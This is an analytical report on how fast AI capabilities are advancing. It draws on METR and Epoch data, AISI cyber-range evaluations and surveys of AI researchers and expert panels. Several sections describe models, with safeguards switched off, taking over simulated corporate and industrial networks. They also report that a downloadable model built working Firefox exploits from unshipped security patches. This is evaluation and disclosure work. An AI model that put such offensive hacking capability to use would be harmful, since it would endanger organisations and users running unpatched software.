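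Estimates of the doubling time for the latest period are shorter still. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in METR's update at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Over the three years a law might take, the first rate would multiply task length by 1,000 and the second by about 380. This difference of less than three weeks in the doubling time has a large effect on long-term plans, even though the data can barely distinguish the two rates.

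If both horizons have doubled every four months since February, by December 2026 they should have reached about 80 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 39 hours and 3 hours.

### From a weak company network to a hardened one

AISI measures hacking ability in two ways. It estimates time horizons from short, self-contained tasks, much as METR does, and it builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack.

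AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a three-year government programme, task length would grow about 23-fold at the first rate and about 200-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

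The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Skill and source | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Software, AISI from METR's data | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months (4 with Mythos Preview) |
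| Hacking, AISI | 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Hacking, Lyptus in The Decoder | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Hacking, Lyptus in The Decoder | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills in one long attack. In *The Last Ones*, an attacker who already has a foothold in a small company's network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version soon succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

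Both networks were weakly protected. AISI then spent five months building a new range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the range had stronger security controls and that its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

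Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of model use, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), said the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

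These results overstate what a criminal could do with the public versions of the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still striking. Models went from a few successes on a weak network to reliable success on a hardened one in eight months, and AISI's new test was already out of date when AISI first used it on the latest models.

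### Whether the record is gradual

Progress on the Epoch index has been gradual. Between September 2024 and June 2026, twelve models in turn beat the record for reasoning models. The largest gain was o1's six points, and no other exceeded about three. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in 2023 and that no model has led for as long since.

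Progress on Zero Energy was abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra always did. The two models score 161 and 169 on the Epoch index, a difference of about seven months of progress at the usual rate.

Long attacks can produce such jumps because a single failure can ruin them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of succeeding at each. If that chance is 90%, the model completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. This rises to 19% if the chance is 95%, and to 72% if it is 99%. Real models can go back and retry a step, so these numbers are only illustrative. But results on *The Last Ones* were similar: Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times.

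A count of completed attacks alone would have shown no progress until April 2026, even though the older model got halfway through the steps. Tests that give credit for partial success can therefore give institutions more warning, at least when testers know which skill to look for.

Other hacking tests show a less sudden change between the same two OpenAI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes the company's tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The older model did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so human ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to what it could do.

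METR's curve looks smooth partly because it averages many tasks. Going by the curve for Opus 4.6, the time horizon has to double six times for average success on tasks of a given length to rise from 25% to 75%, which takes two years at the recent pace. But individual tasks can go from almost certain failure to almost certain success much faster. So a bank or a power company with a good forecast of the average can still be unprepared for the one skill that threatens it.

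Steady exponential growth can also look sudden when it crosses a threshold that matters to people. If a model can do tasks of up to an hour and its horizon doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in a year. For most of that year, someone with an eight-hour job to automate may see little practical benefit. The last doubling then makes the model useful, even though the rate of progress hasn't changed.

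Software security crossed such a threshold in 2026. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Mythos Preview. Some of those organisations had early access to the model to find and fix bugs, so the surge partly reflects a successful defence. It also suddenly gave the people who install patches far more work.

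Attackers do not need the newest models. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same method failed on Chrome. A delay of days or weeks in distributing a patch used to be fairly safe because exploiting it required rare expertise, but developers can no longer assume it is safe.

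### Better algorithms or more computing power

In the December 2026 post that published Anthropic's loss figures, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models had stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their computing power had typically been too high, but he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

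Kaplan can speak with authority only about Anthropic, but public data support what he says. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of six each year. If the computing power used to train a frontier model also grew 2.5-fold a year, the combined effect would equal a 15-fold annual increase in computing power. Algorithms would account for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

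That share depends on how researchers define algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares several estimates. Older work, covering 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, found that algorithms improved about threefold a year. The post's own analysis, covering 2023 to 2025 and all stages, finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement. It measures the fall in the computing power needed to match a level that somebody has already reached, which may be easier than reaching a new one. With the same 2.5-fold growth in computing power, the algorithms' share would be 55% at a factor of three and 75% at a factor of 16.

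Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some of these estimates may be too low. Researchers outside the companies have to guess how much computing power recent models used. If they guess too high for the newest models, they credit computing power with gains that came from better algorithms.

The timing also supports Kaplan. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of computing capacity added worldwide grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The Epoch index sped up while that growth slowed. This is only indirect evidence, since new chips take time to affect training and companies also use them to serve customers.

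How much of AI progress comes from algorithms rather than computing power affects forecasts, because outsiders can observe computing power far more easily. They can count chips, power stations and data centres, and factories take years to build, so growth in computing power is fairly predictable. A better algorithm may exist for months before anyone outside the company that developed it hears of it. If algorithms are the main cause of progress, a forecaster who watches only the chip supply could miss a large speed-up or slowdown.

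If algorithms account for two thirds of progress and keep improving as before while the computing power used for training stops growing, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to six months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that time horizons and computing power have both grown exponentially since 2019, and assumes that investment in computing power also produces much of the progress in algorithms. A chip shortage would then slow algorithmic progress too, and the doubling time would become longer than six months. The paper's model assumes that software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, so it can't show whether one is likely.

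Knowing the cause of a jump can also help people judge whether it will last. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations for Anthropic's unusually large gain in spring 2026. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind on the index. It might have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of computing power, bringing forward gains that would otherwise have come later. Models might have learned general skills for working as agents, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd doubted the last explanation at the time. Kaplan's statement and METR's later assessment make it less likely that a one-time burst of computing power was the main cause, though Mythos may have been one of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

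### Full benchmarks and tidy tasks

Models become harder to measure as they improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a test of how efficiently a model solves unfamiliar puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a hacking test). Under the formula behind the Epoch index, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% would raise another's from 98% to only 99.3%. A few badly written questions could hide a gain that small. Epoch can add harder benchmarks only after someone has made them.

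Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR has said that its confidence intervals are "still very wide" and that it is adding more long tasks. AISI has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To keep the tasks hard enough to compare models, AISI limits how much text a model may process on each one. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Its published figures therefore understate what an attacker could do by letting a model process more text.

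Leaving out any single model used for AISI's February estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, so the trend does not depend on one unusual model. But the choice of tasks affects the results for every model, and METR acknowledges that its own trend is somewhat sensitive to it. Some tasks that people do quickly are also hard for AI, so a different set of eight-hour tasks could give a noticeably different result.

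Most of these tests are also tidier than real work, where an employee may have to work out what a client wants, notice that a colleague's figures are wrong, or decide that a project isn't worth finishing. In AISI's simulated networks, models face no penalty for setting off alarms, which a real attacker would need to avoid.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is good evidence that models with high scores cannot yet replace skilled researchers, at least at Epoch. It is weaker evidence that they are far from doing so, because counting only passes can hide progress below the pass mark, as counting only completed attacks did on *The Last Ones*.

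## What surveys of AI researchers say about the pace

The Epoch index and METR's time horizon show how fast AI has improved. Legislators and schools also need forecasts, and AI researchers seem the obvious people to ask. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times, with 352 responding in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Their forecasts changed sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

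### How AI Impacts runs the surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organization found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total. AI Impacts first tried the survey on two random groups of about a thousand, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. After comparing the response rates, it decided to pay everyone. About 15% of the people it could reach answered at least one question.

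Each respondent sees only a random selection of the questions, so a given question may get only a few hundred answers, but those answers come from a fair sample of everyone who took part. AI Impacts also words some questions differently for different groups to find out how much the wording matters.

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. They are therefore estimating when machines could do all the work, and employers might take decades longer to use them.

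Half of the respondents name the years by which they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that shows probability rising over time. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives that person a probability F(t) for every year t. It then averages the curves of all N people:

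P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.

The headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

That date can be quite different from the median expert's. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 20%, 90% and 98%. The average is 43%, but the median is only 20%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that, for every milestone he plotted, a few confident people pull the average above the median in the early years and a few doubters pull it below in the later years.

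The curves don't always fit the answers well either. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves, but they barely changed the combined forecast.

### When machines could do every task

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The table shows the 50% dates from both surveys, with those from 2016 for comparison. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

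| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months. Researchers from the newly added venues gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML, so the larger pool of invitees does not explain the change. The expected wait fell from about 37 years in the 2022 survey to about 24 in the 2023 survey. An education ministry that had planned around the 2022 forecast would have lost over a third of its time to prepare.

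The same averaged forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. A government that needs three years to pass a law would have had to start in 2024 to be ready for that possibility. The later 50% date, which is much better known, suggests far less urgency.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or finding and patching a security flaw. Researchers expected 21 of them sooner and 11 later, and the average date became one year earlier. The change was small partly because a task expected within five years cannot become thirteen years earlier. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers in 2023 expected 15 later than those surveyed in 2016 had. Researchers had apparently become more confident that machines would eventually master every task, but did not expect the next steps to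 come much faster.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecasts have become earlier again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher in the survey did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

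The results were also out of date by the time they were published. Between the researchers' answers and publication, the record on the Epoch index rose from 143 points, set by o1, to above 160.

### Two dates for nearly the same thing

The 2023 survey's forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, which is odd because the two definitions are so similar. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. The gap was over sixty years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

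Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only respondents asked about HLMI read the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Those asked about full automation first had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date for full automation.

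Researchers are also badly split on full automation. Asked about 2080 or 2100, many think it almost impossible by then and many others think it almost certain, so the average describes hardly anyone's view. Using the original method, Adamczewski calculated that the averaged forecast reaches an 80% chance of full automation in 2110 for tasks and in 2843 for occupations. The 2843 date mostly reflects how many respondents doubt that full automation will ever happen, rather than any serious opinion about the labour market that far ahead.

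Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted this range than a single year, and he also wants them to see how much experts disagree. The middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%. This is a real improvement on quoting 2047 alone, which he found had been reported far more widely than the later date for occupations. But pooling cannot show which answer researchers would stand by if somebody pointed out the contradiction.

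How respondents are asked to express their uncertainty affects the forecasts almost as much. The 2023 survey randomly assigned researchers either to name a year for a given chance of HLMI or to give the chance for a set year. Those who named a year typically said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. Those who gave a probability typically said 30% for 20 years ahead, and reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

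AI Impacts' published date of 2047 gives equal weight to two forms of the question. If AI Impacts had asked everyone to name a year, the date would have been 2040, and if it had asked everyone for probabilities, 2057. This is a good reason to distrust the date, but not the change since 2022, because AI Impacts used the same mixture in both surveys. Even the 34-year forecast from the probability form was shorter than the combined forecast in 2022.

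### Whether progress is speeding up

AI Impacts also asks researchers which area of AI they have worked in longest, and whether it advanced faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 67% and 10% in 2016.

These answers are about the past, which researchers know better than the future, and most respondents in every survey said progress had sped up. It is less clear what they meant by that. Suppose a measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles every seven months. A researcher who has worked in the field for 28 months has seen it rise from 1 to 4 in the first half of that time and from 4 to 16 in the second. The second gain is four times as large as the first, though the doubling time never changed. Many of the 60% may have been describing ordinary exponential growth.

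People also tend to leave fields that stagnate, so those who remain will have seen more progress than average. The share who reported a speed-up was highest in 2016, long before the acceleration that Epoch AI measured in 2024. The answers are evidence against AI advancing by the same amount each year, but we can't tell from them whether the doubling time is getting shorter, which matters most to an institution with a fixed response time.

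Grace and colleagues made their own forecast from a related question. They asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If an area had gone a third of the way in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation of labour. This lends some support to the earlier date, but the projection covers only the researchers' own areas and assumes no acceleration.

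### After human-level AI

The survey questions most relevant to the dispute over takeoff are about an intelligence explosion. Each respondent gets one of three such questions, and just under 300 people answered each one in 2023. In one, respondents read the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technology could advance more than ten times as fast within five years, and they estimate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In the other two, they assume that HLMI exists and predict what would follow.

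| What researchers judged in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | About even |
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within 2 years of HLMI | 20% |
| The same within 30 years of HLMI | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% |
| The same within 30 years of HLMI | 60% |

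The median answer was only narrowly "even chance", and would have been "unlikely" if about ten of the 299 respondents had chosen one category lower. AI Impacts reports that 47% rated the argument unlikely or quite unlikely, while 29% rated it likely or quite likely. Interpolating between the 20% and 80% answers gives roughly a one in three chance of a dramatic speed-up within five years of HLMI. The median researcher does not expect an intelligence explosion but thinks it could well happen. All of these medians were the same in 2016 except the last, which was then 50%.

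Earlier experts had taken a similar view of what follows human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The groups expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached human level. Bostrom classes a takeoff of that length as slow.

Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 10% answer makes no sense. He argues that once machines can do everything better than people, they are already vastly better. The definition of HLMI supports him. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so by the time it overtakes people at its worst task, it will probably be far ahead at most of the rest. Under AI Impacts' wording, machines also count as vastly better if they are only vastly cheaper.

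A researcher could defend a low estimate by pointing to physical work. When robots first become better plumbers than any human, making them vastly better or cheaper might require new factories and take more than two years. But 10% still looks low for machines that could also do all the research needed to improve themselves. The respondents may have pictured HLMI as AI roughly equal to a person, which is much less than the definition requires.

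It would be a mistake to conclude from these answers that society has thirty years to adapt. The thirty years begin only when machines can do every task, and society would have to cope with mass automation well before then. The feedback loop could also start sooner, because AI could speed up AI research without being able to do every other task. Researchers seem to have noticed this difference. Of the four jobs that AI Impacts asks about, AI researcher was the only one that respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to master sooner than respondents in 2016 had.

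### How fast researchers want AI to improve

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". Overall, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few answers.

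AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, which ruled out the objection that politicians raise most often, that slowing down would let a rival company or China get ahead. Even without that worry, only about a third of researchers wanted AI to slow down. Among the fifth who wanted a drastic change, three times as many wanted AI to go much faster as much slower.

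However, "current speed" meant the speed in October 2023. Epoch AI later estimated that the pace of progress on its index had nearly doubled from April 2024. By that measure, the 62% who preferred the current speed or slower have since seen much faster progress than they wanted. The 23% who asked for "somewhat faster" may also have seen a bigger increase than they wanted.

In the same survey, 70% of researchers said that society should give safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. Since 65% wanted AI progress to continue at its current speed or faster, at least a third of researchers, and perhaps many more, must have wanted more safety research without a slowdown.

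Support for slowing down may have grown since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Neither result is directly comparable with the 35%, because AI Impacts did not offer "stopping" as an answer and the employees who signed the statement were self-selected. The employees also asked only for the ability to slow down, which some of them may hope never to use.

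### Who answered and what they know

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, so its results could be misleading if their views differ from those of respondents. If 60% of respondents hold a view but only 50% of nonrespondents do, the share among everyone contacted is 51.5%, close to an even split.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey, whose median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something as bad as human extinction, may have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about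 the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

Grace is defending her own work, but that last comparison is strong evidence that worried activists did not produce the 5% figure. Her response rate was also higher than the 4% in a larger recent survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

AI Impacts has limited evidence about bias in the forecast dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a representative survey would probably have produced a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts can only check traits it can look up, such as gender, country and citations, and not how much somebody knows about the newest models. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average author, and $50 is not much of an incentive for a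 senior engineer at a frontier company. Such engineers may know the most about what is coming, because the companies keep their strongest models and much of their research secret. A university researcher who publishes at NeurIPS may learn of a breakthrough months after it happens.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to forecast it. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes the next day, but researchers who predict HLMI get no such practice. Their contradictory answers about tasks and occupations suggest that many of them had not thought the question through before AI Impacts asked it. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates, and would rather people respond with urgent, more careful analysis than act on the exact numbers. She adds that governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology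 assumes something about its future.

None of the survey answers measures whether institutions can cope. In the closest question, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern eleven possible problems deserve over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Those answers combine how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, and respondents did not say whether they expected laws or schools to deal with it.

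In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This forecast bears on courts, because a judge hearing an appeal against an automated benefits decision would want those reasons. Lawyers know more than AI researchers about whether courts could do without them, or refuse to accept decisions that lack them.

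## What panels of experts and superforecasters expect

AI Impacts surveys only AI researchers, and it pays them the same however accurate their forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tries to avoid both limitations with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, the institute has surveyed 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public roughly every month, and it plans to continue for at least three years.

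### How the panel works

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, and researchers at policy institutes. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is one of the paper's many co-authors.

Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on Murphy and colleagues' lists had completed at least one survey. Participation was highest among policy researchers (96 of 881) and lowest among people in industry (57 of 1,640). Murphy and colleagues give more weight to under-represented groups and report that this leaves their main conclusions unchanged. But they can correct only for traits they can observe. If the engineers who know most about unreleased models ignore surveys, weighting other people's answers won't recover what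 those engineers know.

The panel pays its members partly for accuracy, using scoring rules under which they do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.25 for saying either 10% or 50%. This only works for questions whose answers can be checked, so the panel can't pay members in 2026 for the accuracy of their forecasts for 2050. The organisers hope to find out whether people who do well on short-term questions also hold distinctive views about the long term.

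Panellists take the work fairly seriously. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. On most questions, panellists give a range. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The best estimate of the share in late 2024 was about 4%, although the survey had shown panellists an older estimate of 2%.

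About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If they settled every disagreement, the standard deviation of their forecasts would shrink by only about 30%. Profession explains little of the disagreement, since economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and people in industry gave similar forecasts as groups. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did.

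### Three scenarios for 2030

Much of the panel's work relies on three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios in a separate survey and summarises them roughly as follows.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
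| Moderate | Automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | Compresses years of research into months or days | Surpasses every freelance engineer | Robots can help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI can exercise it about as cheaply and reliably as a person in 2025. It doesn't have to be in use, so a hospital's refusal to let AI read its scans, for example, doesn't affect which scenario fits.

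### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the panel's first report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. If there really were almost a one in four chance that AI would surpass people at most work by 2030, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law should have started on one immediately.

But the survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress, not how probable each scenario was (quoted in Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*). On average, respondents expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That figure doesn't show how likely they thought the scenario was. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that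 she will win.

The two numbers are related, but only through assumptions about how panellists will vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects a share b to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best forecast of the share is then

S = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which gives p = (S − b) / (a − b).

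If S is 23%, an expert who expects 90% of her colleagues to call progress rapid if it is, and 10% to call it rapid if it isn't, must put the chance of rapid progress at about 16%. If she expects 90% and 20%, the chance is only 4%, and if she expects 70% and 0%, it is 33%. She could even be certain that progress will be moderate and expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through similar examples and raises a further difficulty, which is that many panellists probably misread the question. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what it was asking. At least one superforecaster has admitted to answering as if it wanted a plain probability. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

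The institute corrected its report within weeks. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. The organisers defended asking about the panel because people in 2030 may dispute which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. Paying forecasters for accuracy also requires an answer that somebody can check. They added that this was one of eighteen questions and that their main findings had other support. titotal accepts both points, but would have asked experts directly for their own probabilities and added a second question to be scored. That seems right, since policymakers would learn more from experts' own probabilities, even unscored, than from a panel forecast they can't interpret.

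Bouchard originally complained that the options included no scenario in which AI stagnated, and that even the slow one included household robots that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect until 2032. If the lowest option describes considerable progress, respondents may treat considerable progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that someone who expected stagnation could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

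Those panellists have a better case now, at least for software. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete fourteen-hour tasks half the time. That is well beyond half of all one-day jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. For programmers, the slow scenario for 2030 now looks much like the stagnation that Bouchard wanted as an option, but for household robots it still requires a good deal of progress.

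The top of the range has the same problem. An expert who expects AI to slightly outperform the best people by 2030 and one who expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 both have to choose "rapid", though society would have far less time to adapt in the second case. Murphy said he would not use the question to inform his views on such extremes.

### Impact by 2040 and the date of AGI

In April and May 2026, the panel answered simpler questions about the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9 (a technology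 of the millennium). Level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans.

Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, so they thought it 70% likely to matter at least as much as electricity. Among panel members who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

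Opinion has moved slightly towards a larger impact. Three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. If the length of task that AI can do was doubling every four months, it grew almost fivefold between the two surveys. Experts who had foreseen that growth would have had no reason to change their forecasts. But the panel hadn't foreseen all of it. A programming score that the median expert expected by the end of 2030 was reached soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

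Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but they expect the transformation to take decades, whereas the panel was forecasting the impact by 2040. For AI to have as large an impact as electricity within fourteen years, employers, schools and courts would have to change considerably faster than factories did when they adopted the electric motor.

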